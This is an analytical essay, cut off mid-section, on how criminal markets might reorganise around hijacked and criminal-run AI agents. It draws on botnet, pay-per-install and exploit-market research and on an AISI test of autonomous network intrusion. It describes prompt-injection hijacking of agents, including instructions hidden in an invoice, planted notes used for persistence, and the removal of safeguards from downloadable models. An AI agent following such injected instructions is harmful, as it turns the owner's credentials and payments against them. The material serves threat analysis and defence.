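# How Criminal Markets May Reorganize Around Autonomous AI Agents

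## What is being forecast, and how do criminal cyber markets work?

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, with little human direction. A chatbot asked about a late delivery explains how to complain, while an agent can search its owner's mailbox for the order, fill in the shop's complaint form and enter the refund in the accounts. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how developers build software-writing agents. They train a model to produce function calls, which are short commands to read or write a named file, alongside its ordinary text. A surrounding program finds and carries out these commands, then adds further material to the model's next input. This cycle repeats until the job ends.

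Work of this kind requires credentials: passwords, API keys (codes with which one program identifies itself to another), tokens or certificates that let their holder use a system. Most systems check the credential, not the person or program presenting it, so a thief can use a stolen one. Agents now hold credentials in important systems. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, CISA (2026), described agentic systems as increasingly part of "mission-critical environments" when it issued joint guidance on them in May with the National Security Agency and the cyber agencies of Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand.

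An outsider can sometimes steer an agent without stealing anything first. In prompt injection, the outsider hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its owner. For example, a supplier's invoice might contain white text telling the accounts agent to change the supplier's bank details. The name recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent that attack with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, an advisory post from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says that a language model makes no such distinction internally. The post recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a program with real authority that an outsider can trick into misusing it. Filters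 and extra training can make the attack harder, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, quotes the post as calling prompt injection a "residual risk" that no product can fully remove.

### Two populations of agents

A hijacked agent is one that a legitimate owner deployed and that a criminal has turned to their own use. For the criminal, it is loot that comes with the owner's credentials and a place in the owner's business, and the owner pays its running costs. A criminal-run agent is one that a criminal sets up and directs. It is closer to labour, because it does work that the criminal would otherwise do by hand or buy from a specialist. A single crime can involve both, as when a criminal-run agent writes the invoice that hijacks an accounts agent. As hijacked agents become more common, what criminals can steal and sell changes. The spread of criminal-run agents instead affects which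 criminals still have work.

The forecast covers the prices criminals charge one another, how they divide their labour, and which victims they choose. It leaves out espionage and sabotage by states. A government does not need to profit from stealing secrets, so reasoning from profit gives little guidance about what it will do. The forecast does include states as buyers in criminal markets, because their purchases affect prices whatever their motives. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026), the European police agency's yearly assessment of internet crime, calls state-linked groups "simply another customer" of criminal services.

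### Who sells what to whom

Ransomware attacks involve nearly every stage of the criminal supply chain. In these attacks, criminals encrypt or steal an organisation's data and demand money to restore it or keep it private. *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, traces such an attack from the first stolen password to the last currency exchange. Europol's assessment updates parts of this account to 2025.

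The chain begins with tool makers, who write malicious software and sell or rent it. A common product is the stealer, a program that copies saved passwords, browser cookies and card details from an infected machine. Stealers rent for hundreds to thousands of dollars a month. Ransomware can be cheap. The NCSC and NCA found the source code of one strain, Dharma, on sale for $2,000, and Europol puts the price of access to LockBit 5.0, released in September 2025, at about $500. Tool makers also trade in exploits, which are working methods of using a flaw to make a system do what its owner did not allow. They pay specialists to disguise malware so that antivirus programs miss it.

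Criminals sell stolen credentials on online marketplaces, typically for less than $100 each, or to access brokers, who break into organizations and sell the way in to others. Brokers buy credentials in bulk or scan the internet for vulnerable machines. They sort what they get by testing that each login works, estimating how many computers it could reach, identifying the company and looking up its value in commercial databases. They then resell the access for thousands of dollars. Much of the price difference is presumably payment for the sorting, since the password itself may have cost very little. NCSC and NCA say the great majority of ransomware incidents result from this process of gathering access in bulk and filtering it later, with few victims chosen in advance.

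The attacker buys ransomware and access to a victim's network, moves through the network, copies the valuable files and starts the encryption. The attacker is often an affiliate, a criminal who carries out attacks with a gang's software and shares the ransom with the gang. The attacker can sell only to the victim, who pays for a decryption key and a promise not to release the copied files.

Criminal businesses stay online with the help of "bulletproof" hosting firms, which rent out servers and ignore complaints and court orders. Europol describes servers sub-leased several times across different countries, which leaves investigators with late or partial records. Other sellers route criminal traffic through household internet connections so that it looks like ordinary home browsing. Some of these connections come from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers controlled together.

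Bargaining with the victim has also become a separate service. Ransomware platforms offer negotiation services to their affiliates, and in August 2025 a group called DragonForce began selling analysis of stolen files, along with call scripts and draft letters to frighten the victim. Its fee can exceed 20% of the ransom.

The launderer comes last, taking traceable cryptocurrency or stolen bank funds and returning money that is safer to spend. This step is the cash-out, which turns stolen data, access or funds into spendable money. One laundering service, Cryptomixer, blended many customers' bitcoin to hide its origin. It handled more than €1.3 billion between 2016 and November 2025, when Swiss and German police shut it down.

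The list describes functions more than people, since one criminal can fill several roles and some gangs keep nearly all of them in house.

### From tools to services

This specialization developed after the 1980s, when, according to Hughes and colleagues, hackers were a small population of skilled enthusiasts who built their own tools. In the 1990s, beginners gathered around them and ran programs they barely understood. A market developed for tools that were hard to use, followed by a market for help configuring them. Sellers discovered that they could earn more by packaging the tool with the support and charging for the result. For example, customers paid to have a website flooded with traffic instead of buying a program to do it. Researchers call this arrangement cybercrime-as-a-service.

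*Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization*, by Thomas, Huang and colleagues, mapped the underground economy in 2015. An early spammer had to send the email, collect the addresses, build the shop, stock the goods, take payment and handle complaints. In the paper's later example, a seller of counterfeit handbags on Twitter does almost none of this. The seller buys fake accounts from a supplier, who pays for proxy connections, for workers to solve the puzzles that keep out bots, and for foreign SIM cards to pass phone checks. Others provide the web address and the hosting. An affiliate program takes the order, processes the card, arranges delivery from the factory and pays the seller a commission.

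The map separates profit centres, which take money from victims, from support centres, which earn fees from other criminals. Support centres' income ultimately comes from profit centres, so a new supply of hijacked agents increases the chain's total income only if someone can extract money from outside it. Thomas and colleagues also warned that researchers mostly see the criminals who advertise on forums, and they left open how widely criminals had adopted the market. Groups that do everything themselves leave fewer traces, which probably makes the trade look more fragmented than it is.

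Services displaced tools because customers could not operate the tools themselves. This suggests that if criminal-run agents can operate them, part of what service sellers charge for loses its value. The parts that depend on trust, hardware or contacts in the banking system would hold their value longer.

### The attacker's profit

A simple equation makes these effects comparable:

profit = N·p·v − N·c − F − E

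| Symbol | Meaning | Roles with most influence on it (inference) |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of targets reached | Access brokers, hosts |
| p | Chance of success against each target | Tool makers, access brokers |
| v | Money kept per success, after cash-out | Negotiators, launderers |
| c | Cost per target | Access brokers, attackers |
| F | Fixed cost: what the attack costs to develop, however many targets it then reaches | Tool makers |
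| E | Expected cost of punishment: the chance of being caught times the loss that follows | Hosts, launderers |

The equation combines two published ones. In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a Microsoft Research paper, Herley requires only that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks, exceed the cost, including the cost of finding victims and turning access into money. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) multiply the profit per exploit by the number of people affected and subtract the cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit. Separating p, c and E shows more clearly where agents might make a difference. Criminal-run agents should mainly affect c and F, because they replace labour. Hijacked agents count as targets, so their number limits N, and v depends largely on what their owners allow them to do.

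Collecting the terms that grow with N gives profit = N·(p·v − c) − (F + E). Each additional target contributes p·v − c on average, and these contributions have to cover F + E before the attacker earns anything. Setting profit to zero yields the break-even number of targets:

N = (F + E) / (p·v − c)

The formula holds only when p·v is larger than c. Otherwise each new target loses money and no campaign is big enough to pay.

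As an example with invented numbers, suppose an attack costs $30,000 to develop and the expected punishment is equivalent to losing another $10,000. Each target costs $2 to reach, one in fifty falls victim, and each success leaves the criminal with $500. The expected gain per target, p·v, is $10, so the margin is $8 and the attack breaks even at 40,000 / 8 = 5,000 targets. At 20,000 targets, the expected profit is $120,000.

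Break-even is more sensitive to some of these figures than to others. Halving the fixed cost lowers it to 3,125 targets. Halving v, perhaps because banks reverse more transfers, cuts the margin from $8 to $3 and raises break-even to about 13,300. If the cost per target rises from $2 to $10, the attack never pays. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, derived the same threshold in a different way. If 1% of people are viable victims, the net gain from a viable one must exceed 99 times the cost of an attack before it pays to attack everyone. Attacks that require human attention for each target tend to fail that test, so mass attacks have been crude.

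Fixed costs explain why attackers prefer popular software. Carlini and colleagues point out that an exploit for a program with 10,000 users costs less than one for a program with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. In the invented example, the attacker loses $16,000 on a product with 3,000 users. If development cost only $5,000, the same product would bring a $9,000 profit. Carlini and colleagues expected language models to make obscure software worth attacking, and to allow attacks that are both broad and tailored to each victim. In one experiment, they had models search half a million emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. The models found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional scanning tool, but the search cost roughly $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the tool. Carlini and colleagues judged such attacks still too expensive for wide use in 2025, and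 expected falling model prices to change that.

However, they understate how much errors reduce the attacker's profit. They write that if 10% of attempts fail because the model reported a flaw that doesn't exist, the attacker loses 10% of the value. Revenue does fall by 10%, but costs stay the same, so in the invented example with 20,000 targets, reducing p by a tenth reduces profit by a sixth.

Outsiders overestimate v more easily than any other term. Banks can reverse most transfers made with a stolen password, so the thief needs money mules, who accept the reversible transfer and send the money on irreversibly. Each mule lasts for one or two transactions. In Herley's account, the business is limited by the supply of mules rather than passwords, which fits reports that stolen credentials sell for a tiny fraction of the balances in the accounts. The harm to victims can also be much larger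 than v. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which estimates risk from the victims' side, models ten-person ransomware crews that each make 200 attempts a year and succeed in 6.4% of them. Each success causes $800,000 of damage but brings in only about $165,000 in ransom. In this model, p·v is about $10,600 per attempt, before subtracting laundering costs and the ransomware gang's share. At that rate, a crew can afford days of skilled work on each target, while a mass phishing campaign could not.

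E is small for many of the people involved. The National Crime Agency acknowledges in its foreword to the white paper that it is hard to convict criminals in uncooperative countries, and it focuses on disrupting the services they share. This suggests that such operations work more through F and c than through E, because criminals have to rebuild or replace what they lose.

The equation also treats p, v, c and E as constants, but in practice they change with N. Large campaigns alert defenders and attract rival criminals and more police attention. The break-even number is therefore a minimum size for an attack and a poor guide to how far it can grow. This limitation matters most for a shared model, one AI model on which many separately owned agents run, because an attacker might then reach all of them for a single fixed cost. How far the attack could spread beyond that model depends on attack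 transfer, the degree to which an attack developed against one model also works on others.

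## What did botnets show about selling hijacked machines in bulk?

An attacker who reaches thousands of targets at once still has to make money from them. Botnet operators have faced this problem since the 2000s. Between 2008 and 2011, three research teams infiltrated the trade and recorded what hijacked machines cost, what they did and how much money they brought in. The prices are old, but the reasons behind them are directly relevant to hijacked agents.

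### How a botnet earns money

A botnet operator first has to get a program running on other people's computers, for example through an email attachment, a rigged web page or a download with malware bundled in. The program then contacts the operator's servers for instructions. *Spamalytics* (Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues, 2008) describes how this worked in Storm, a large botnet that sent spam. Ordinary infected machines requested work, better-connected ones relayed the requests, and a handful of master servers sent back message templates and lists of email addresses. Each machine sent its batch, reported which messages had gone through and requested more.

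Kanich and colleagues trace the demand for such machines to blacklists. Mail servers began refusing messages from addresses known for spam, so spammers needed a steady supply of addresses that were not yet blacklisted. Storm machines that could not send email still took part in denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. Other botnets steal bank passwords, fake clicks on advertisements, or act as proxies, passing on a customer's traffic so it seems to come from the victim's address.

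An operator can do all this alone or rent the machines out. The operators of Cutwail, another spam botnet, gave customers a web page for designing campaigns, an instruction manual and a support team. Customers could test each message against a spam filter before sending it.

### What an infected machine cost

Botnet operators could also buy infections through pay-per-install services. The customer supplies a program and pays the service to run it on an agreed number of machines in chosen countries. Many services buy access to those machines from independent suppliers, some of whom run their own botnets and want extra income from them.

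In *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four of these services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the services' software and sent repeated requests for customers' malware from up to 15 countries. They downloaded just over a million files, 9,153 of them distinct, and found that 12 of the 20 most common malware families of the time used such services. They took their prices from sellers' advertisements. In *The Underground Economy of Spam*, Stone-Gross, Holz and colleagues found a second set of prices in a copy of Spamdot.biz, a closed forum where spammers traded.

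| Location of machines | Caballero and colleagues, per thousand | Stone-Gross and colleagues, per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $100–180 (also Britain) | $125 |
| Europe | $20–160 (excluding Britain) | $35 |
| Asia | about $7–8 | $13 |

A single machine therefore cost between about one cent and 18 cents. Stone-Gross and colleagues suggested that American machines cost more because they had faster and more reliable connections, but in their own records, machines from nearly all regions sent spam about equally well. The downloads that Caballero and colleagues collected point to a different explanation. One spam program went to every country alike. A fake antivirus program, whose sellers needed victims who could read the warning and pay by a supported method, went mainly to Europe and the United States. One click-fraud program went only to the United States. Buyers probably paid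 more for American machines mainly to reach richer owners.

The forum's sellers also charged more when the buyer's program would be the only malware on the machine. The pay-per-install services did not offer this, and buyers could hardly have checked. When Caballero and colleagues ran one service's downloader in a controlled setting, it downloaded at least ten other programs in under ten minutes, including password stealers, spam software and a second service's downloader. Each added program made the owner more likely to notice and clean the machine, so every sale made earlier buyers' infections less valuable. Some suppliers even bought infections from one service and sold them to another, apparently to profit from the price difference. A buyer who paid about 12 cents got only a share in a machine, and ten buyers at about that price would have brought the sellers $1.25.

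The third influence was how long a machine stayed useful. Cutwail's machines regularly checked whether they were on public blacklists. About 13% were listed within an hour of coming online, 46% within three hours and 75% within six. Mail servers refused more messages from listed machines, and the forum's sellers charged extra for "clean" ones. Spammers on the forum reported that a botnet could lose half its machines in a day.

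### What the buyers could earn

Kanich and colleagues estimated the revenue from spam sent through the Storm botnet by running eight of its relays on their own computers. They changed the links in spam instructions passing through the relays so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Nearly 350 million emails for an online pharmacy produced 28 attempted purchases worth $2,732 in total, or one for every 12.4 million emails. The team estimated that it had handled about 1.5% of Storm's output, which would put the whole pharmacy campaign's revenue at around $3.5 million a year. With only 28 attempted purchases, chance could shift that figure by a fifth, and the team warned against applying its results to other campaigns.

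Hired spam cost up to $80 per million messages at the time. At that price, the campaign would have cost nearly $28,000 to send, ten times its sales revenue. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's operators were probably sending the pharmacy spam for themselves, because no outside customer could have afforded the price.

Stone-Gross and colleagues studied Cutwail, a spam botnet that was rented out, using data from its control servers. In August 2010 they reported the servers to the companies hosting them, and some of these companies gave them access to 16 servers. The servers held records of 1.7 trillion attempted emails, of which receiving mail servers had accepted 517 billion. An average of 121,336 IP addresses were online each day. Advertisements on a forum offered botnets that could send 100 million emails a day for $10,000 a month, or about $3.33 per million emails at full capacity.

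That rate is close to what a pharmacy spammer could earn. Storm's campaign sold $7.86 worth of goods per million emails, and pharmacies paid spammers a 40–50% commission, which leaves about $3.10 to $3.90. These figures come from two botnets, two years apart, so the match may be a coincidence, but it is what one would expect if the price depended on how much the emails earned. Smaller customers paid $100 to $500 per million, so they needed emails that earned far more. Phishing, which tricks people into giving up passwords, was the most common type of campaign on Cutwail's servers.

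A machine's earnings also depended heavily on who was using it, and most of its earning power came from what the buyer added after the purchase. Cutwail's customers sent between 2,571 and 341,980 emails a day from each active machine, worth between less than one cent and $1.14 at the bulk rate. The customer with the most machines had the lowest output per machine. Stone-Gross and colleagues attribute much of the gap to poor address lists and to the way the software divided up the work.

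The same figures may explain why Cutwail relied on countries where hijacked machines were cheap, with India alone supplying 38% of them. Stone-Gross and colleagues estimated that its operators made $1.7 million to $4.2 million between June 2009 and August 2010, or roughly $4,000 to $10,000 a day. The lower total equals the number of accepted emails multiplied by the bulk rate, so it is probably income before the cost of machines. Replacing half the botnet every day would have cost about $800 at Asian prices, which the operators could have afforded, and $7,600 at American prices, which might have wiped out their profit.

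Spam was one of the lower-earning uses of hijacked machines. *Business Model of a Botnet* (Putman, Abhishta and Nieuwenhuis, 2018) compiled monthly revenue from four published cases. The last column shows each case's monthly revenue divided by its number of machines.

| Use | Machines | Monthly revenue | Revenue per machine (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service for hire | 30,000 | $26,000 | $0.87 |
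| Spam | 10,000 | $300,000 | $30 |
| Click fraud | 140,000 | under $25 million | under $179 |
| Bank fraud | 30,000 | $18.8 million | $627 |

These figures are rough, and each row rests on a single case. The bank-fraud row comes from a theft of $47 million in ten weeks, which is unlikely to be typical. The click-fraud figure measures what advertisers lost, which may be more than the criminals received. The spam figure of $30 per machine is probably too high, because the revenue appears to be the estimate for Storm as a whole, and more than 31,000 Storm machines contacted the researchers' eight relays during the pharmacy campaign alone.

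Even so, every use in the table brought in several times the nine cents that Putman and colleagues assume an infection costs. Competition does not seem to have raised the price of machines to match, most likely because machines were plentiful and the other things a buyer needed were not. A bank thief with 30,000 infected computers still needed money mules to complete the cash-out. Putman and colleagues allow 3% for transaction fees, or $564,000 a month in the bank-fraud case, against $2,805 for the infections. They conclude that the money handlers gained the most. Denial of service was the exception, because it earned so little that hosting and infections took about a quarter of revenue.

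### Botnets since 2025 and the market in home connections

Several large botnets that investigators disrupted in 2025 and 2026 made money from advertising fraud and from renting out home or office internet connections as residential proxies. Proxy customers include criminals who take over accounts and companies that collect web pages in bulk, some of them for AI projects.

*How residential proxy networks are hiding hackers in your home* (Whittaker, 2026) lists the products that carry proxy software: cheap streaming boxes, digital picture frames, phone and television apps, browser extensions and pirated games. Google's threat researchers, quoted in The Hacker News (2026), say some people knowingly install the software because they are promised payment for their spare bandwidth, while other devices come with it preloaded or get it from a disguised app.

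The networks are larger than the spam botnets of 2010. Google's *We're taking legal action against the BadBox 2.0 botnet* (2025) puts that botnet at more than 10 million devices. *Twenty Million US IP Connections Used by Proxy Services* (Muncaster, 2026) reports an estimate of 20 million connections in the United States alone, made by a campaign group, the Digital Citizens Alliance. Such figures should not be added together, because the networks overlap. Decipher's *Google Disrupts IPIDEA Residential Proxy Network* (2026) reports that Google found the same devices in several providers' networks, probably because providers resell one another's connections. Google has also seen proxy operators who lost part of their network buy replacement capacity from competitors, which they could hardly do if customers cared which machines they got.

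Sellers in this market still use the old pay-per-install model, and sometimes the manufacturer arranges the infection. Krebs (2026) reports in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies* that Google found a Chinese manufacturer, Videostrong, had shipped television boxes that fetched malware when first switched on. Videostrong then sold access to criminal customers and loaded their programs onto the boxes, so one device again served several buyers. Poireault (2026) similarly reports in *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* that devices in a proxy network carried denial-of-service malware.

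Other operators sell only the connection. Krebs (2026), in *'Popa' Botnet Linked to Publicly-Traded Israeli Firm*, describes software that only registers a device, keeps a connection open and carries traffic on demand. One burst of web scraping that investigators linked to Popa came from 1.4 million addresses. Security firms tied Popa to NetNut, a proxy service owned by the listed company Alarum Technologies. Alarum rejected the word "botnet" and said the software shares bandwidth without compromising devices. Two weeks later the FBI seized hundreds of NetNut's domains, as Krebs reported in *FBI Seizes NetNut Proxy Platform, Popa Botnet* (2026).

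Legal or half-legal demand seems to support higher prices. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software*, a study of four large commercial networks, found that makers of ad injectors and similar unwanted software paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation, well above most of the 2010 malware prices. Such demand also gives sellers a defence, because an investigator has to show that device owners did not consent.

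### How far do hijacked agents resemble bots?

The middle column below draws on the botnet evidence, and the two columns to its right are inference.

| Feature | Hijacked machines | Hijacked agents | Does the finding carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | One program infects thousands | One hidden instruction can reach every agent that reads it | Largely |
| Reputation | Traffic comes from a trusted address | Messages and payments come from the owner's real accounts | Yes, and more strongly |
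| Running costs | The owner pays and rarely notices | The owner pays for model use and may see it on a bill | Partly |
| Resale | Ten or more programs share a machine | Many buyers can copy the same files, but only one can spend the money | Partly |
| Lifetime | Infections outlast a single job | Control may end when the job does | Doubtful |
| Variation | Mostly by country, from one cent to 18 | By permissions, from reading public pages to paying invoices | No |
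| Cash-out | Scarcer than machines | Still scarce, though some agents can make payments | Largely |

The finding most likely to carry over to AI agents is that the price of a hijacked machine depended on what the next buyer could earn from it after all other expenses, not on the harm to its owner. A hijacked agent that can read a company's entire archive may therefore sell cheaply if no one knows how to make money from the archive.

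Selling by the thousand is harder to transfer to AI agents. It works when buyers can treat the machines in a batch as roughly the same, and agents differ far more than home computers in what their owners allow them to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a criminal hijacks 1,000 agents. Ten can approve payments and are worth $1,000 each to a buyer, while the other 990 are worth ten cents each. The average is about $10.10. A seller who can tell them apart will hold back the ten, and buyers who expect this will offer no more than ten cents each for the rest. Checking all 1,000 to find the ten is worthwhile as long as each check costs less than about $10.

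Ordinary computers varied in value too. A machine in a company's accounts department was worth more than one in a teenager's bedroom, but pay-per-install services sold both at the same rate. Sorting machines by value took skilled work, which access brokers now do and charge for. Agents may be easier to sort, since a hijacked agent can often list its tools and permissions when asked. If so, the trade in hijacked agents would look more like access brokering, with a bulk market for the less valuable ones.

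How long control lasts could matter even more. A botnet operator has a stock of hijacked machines to rent out over time. Prompt injection may give a criminal control of an agent only until it finishes its current task, unless the criminal also steals a credential or plants instructions in notes that the agent will read again. Where control is that brief, the criminal has no stock of agents to rent out, and the hijacking method becomes the product worth selling.

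## How do exploit markets price an attack that works on many targets?

Someone who owns a method of attack can use or sell it many times, while a seller of hijacked machines eventually runs out of stock. Exploits are the best-documented reusable product of this kind. An exploit's price depends mainly on how long it keeps working and how many targets it lets the buyer reach that they couldn't reach more cheaply another way.

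### Three outlets for a new flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in a program can report it to the program's maker for a reward called a bug bounty. They can also sell it to a government, usually through a broker, or to criminals, who buy some exploits outright and rent others. Governments and brokers pay the most for zero-days, which are flaws the maker doesn't yet know about.

Ellis (2026) compiled recent bounty and broker offers in *What Is a Bug Worth?*, and The Hacker News (2026) reported offers from Operation Zero, a Russian broker. The fullest source for criminal prices is an older paper, *Economic Factors of Vulnerability Trade and Exploitation* (Allodi, 2017), which recorded prices on a Russian-language forum between 2010 and 2017.

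| Outlet | What the buyer gets | Published prices |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor bounty | A report, so that the maker can repair the flaw | Apple: up to $2 million for a complete attack. Google's Chrome, before 2017: mostly $1,000 or less |
| Broker or government | A working attack, often with upkeep | Crowdfense, 2024: $5–9 million for phones. Operation Zero: up to $20 million for phones, $4 million for Telegram |
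| Criminal sale | An exploit, usually for a flaw already made public | $100–8,000 per package |
| Criminal rental | Use of a kit of exploits for a few weeks | $150–2,000 |

The broker prices are offers, and sellers seem to receive far less. Peter Williams, the general manager of Trenchant, an American company that makes hacking tools for governments, sold eight exploits to a Russian broker over three years. Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer* reports that the US Treasury has confirmed the buyer was Operation Zero. iTnews' *Seven years' prison for Australian who sold zero-days to Russia* puts the total at $4 million, or $500,000 each. Ellis gives about $162,000 each, an eighth of the $1.3 million Williams had to forfeit. Either figure is a small fraction of $20 million. However, Infosecurity Magazine's *Former Defense Contractor Boss Gets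 7+ Years for Selling Zero Days* describes the goods as exploit "components", and a component should cost less than a complete attack. Trenchant lost $35 million, between 9 and 27 times what Williams earned.

Broker contracts also leave much of the risk with the seller. One former broker told a conference in 2019 that sellers received nothing in advance, a share once the buyer had tested the exploit, and the rest over three to six months. Presumably the instalments protect the buyer if the exploit stops working early. Williams earned extra for follow-on support, which can be a large part of the value. Ellis reports that Mark Dowd, who built exploits and sold them to governments, thinks that within 12 to 18 months, maintaining an exploit for a well-defended phone costs more than finding and developing it did, because any update may break it.

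Criminals pay less partly because they have cheaper alternatives. Ellis notes that a ransomware affiliate does not care whether it gets in with a stolen password, an old exploit or a zero-day, so the cheapest of the three limits what the affiliate will pay for the others. A government that wants to get into one particular person's phone may have no substitute, and it does not need to make money from the access.

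### What criminals paid

Allodi spent about six months building a credible hacker's profile to gain admission to the forum, called RuMarket in the paper. The final sample contained 89 exploits, sold in 38 packages, for 57 flaws in Microsoft, Adobe and Oracle software.

Exploit sellers have to show buyers what they are paying for without revealing enough to give the exploit away. RuMarket's sellers did this by quoting CVE numbers, which identify flaws listed in a public catalogue. In a trial sample of 19 advertisements, Allodi found signs of a sale for five of the nine that quoted CVE numbers, one of the five that gave no details, and none for the only zero-day. The forum therefore traded mainly in attacks on flaws that software makers had already announced, which still work on machines whose owners have not updated them.

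The median price of a package sold outright was $3,000, and most packages held a single exploit. The median was $4,000 for Microsoft Office exploits, compared with $150 for Adobe Flash and $25 for Java. Java exploits also lost value fastest. In Allodi's regression, doubling an exploit's age cut its expected price by about 60% for Java and about 5% for Microsoft products, although the Java estimate rests on only five exploits. Browser makers had begun blocking Java add-ons in 2013, which probably explains both the low price of Java exploits and their rapid loss of value.

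Renting was much cheaper. Grier, Ballard and colleagues (2012), in *Manufacturing compromise*, called this trade exploit-as-a-service, in which attackers pay for a kit or service that breaks into victims' browsers. The kit is a web server loaded with exploits. The customer directs victims to it, and it installs the customer's program on any machine it can break into. On RuMarket the median rent was $400 for two or three weeks, and the median kit held seven exploits. The operator also replaced old exploits and disguised the exploits from antivirus software. The exploits stay on the operator's server, so they are presumably harder for customers to copy, and the operator can spread one fixed cost over many customers.

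Symantec, a security company, had detected mass attacks using 66 of the 78 exploits that had been on sale on the forum for at least a year. That share is unusually high. *When Replay Misranks Vulnerability Patching Rules* (2025) cites data showing attacks on only 2.5–3% of all published flaws in any 30-day period. In Allodi's analysis, a package that sold for twice the price had half the odds of mass attack, and one whose advertisement drew twice as many replies had about twice the odds. These are correlations, and Allodi does not claim that price caused the difference.

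The forum trade later shrank. Trend Micro saw fewer advertisements for exploits of published flaws, and people who had once sold exploits were instead using them and selling the resulting access.

### Why attackers reuse a few exploits

Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams explain these patterns with what they call the work-averse attacker. Each new exploit has a high fixed cost, so an attacker keeps using the old one until it no longer reaches enough machines.

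The profit equation shows why. An attacker who already owns a working exploit gains from a new one only through the extra targets it reaches, written ΔN. If the expected cost of punishment stays the same, the new exploit pays when

ΔN·(p·v − c) > F

With the invented figures used earlier, the margin p·v − c is $8 and the fixed cost F is $30,000, so the new exploit must reach 3,750 targets that the old one cannot. If 20,000 people use the program, the attacker should wait until about 19% of them have patched the old flaw. Until then, a second flaw in the same program is worth little, however severe it is. The rule also favours popular software, where ΔN can be large, and flaws that are easy to exploit, where F is small.

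The evidence mostly fits. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) cites a worldwide record of attacks in which researchers found fewer than twenty zero-days. Two of these together accounted for two million attacks, and the rest accounted for very few. Exploit kits held at most ten exploits, and later only three or four. Attackers used the same exploits for almost two years before replacing them on a large scale. On RuMarket, a new exploit for the same company's software typically appeared about six months after the previous one. Of the 57 flaws, 55 were easy or moderately easy to exploit.

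This evidence covers attacks on internet users in general, mostly on Windows computers. Allodi, writing for USENIX, an association of computing researchers, distinguishes these attacks from targeted ones, in which the attacker chooses exploits to suit the victim. Work aversion therefore applies more to a criminal with a million possible victims than to one trying to get into a particular bank.

### How long a secret flaw lasts

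An exploit for a secret flaw can lose its value when someone else finds the flaw and reports it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the American research institute RAND studied more than 200 of these flaws, known as zero-days, from a private collection. The average flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years. According to Technology Decisions' *Zero-day software vulnerabilities revealed*, a quarter stayed secret for less than 1.5 years and a quarter for more than 9.5, and nothing about a flaw predicted which group it would fall into. Threatpost reported that most of the exploits took less than a month to develop.

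Ablon and Bogart estimated that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7% of such flaws each year. Herr, Schneier and Morris, whose 2017 study Ellis summarizes, found higher rates of rediscovery in public records: 12.7% a year overall, 10.8% for Chrome and 21.9% for Android. If these rates held steady, a flaw's chance of going five years without rediscovery would be about 75% at Ablon and Bogart's rate, 51% at the overall public-record rate and 29% at Android's.

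The two studies may both be right because they measured different populations. RAND's collection held flaws that skilled people had chosen to keep, while public records contain many that were easier to find. The difference matters to governments deciding whether to report the flaws they hold. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that if rediscovery is rare and flaws last a long time, an honest review would seldom favour disclosure. A criminal selling an exploit faces a similar choice between using it slowly and profiting quickly before someone else finds the flaw.

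### What AI does to the cost of an attack

All these prices and lifetimes come from a period when humans found the flaws. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, predict that AI agents will lower the fixed costs of analysing a program, building an exploit and checking that it works.

For the most recent test, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulation of a whole company network that follows many recommended security practices and has no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, AISI's December 2026 report, describes how the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. In April, the best model in AISI's tests had completed an easier simulation in only three of ten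 attempts.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

These figures come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, which reports that the fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The conditions favoured the attacker. *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (Thesis9, 2026) notes that no security team was watching the network, a setup error gave the model a head start, and AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit hacking in the public version. The success rate against a defended company is therefore unknown.

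In the profit equation, the $168 is mainly a cost per target, c, because each run attacks one network from start to finish. Whether low success rates stay profitable, as Zhuo and colleagues argue, therefore depends on how much the criminal collects from each victim. At $168 an attempt, a criminal who collects $165,000 from each successful ransomware attack needs to succeed about once in a thousand attempts to break even, before paying partners and launderers. One who collects $500 needs to succeed once in three. For now, full autonomous attacks are much better suited to targeting companies than households.

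Criminals also need a model that will do the work. Models with downloadable weights are the obvious source, since users can remove their safeguards. AISI found that in 2025 such models trailed the best ones by 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks, and that the gap later narrowed. It warned that downloadable models might take longer to match the most recent jumps in capability.

### More flaws, shorter lives and smaller targets

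Cheaper discovery has three effects on exploit markets, and they do not all help attackers.

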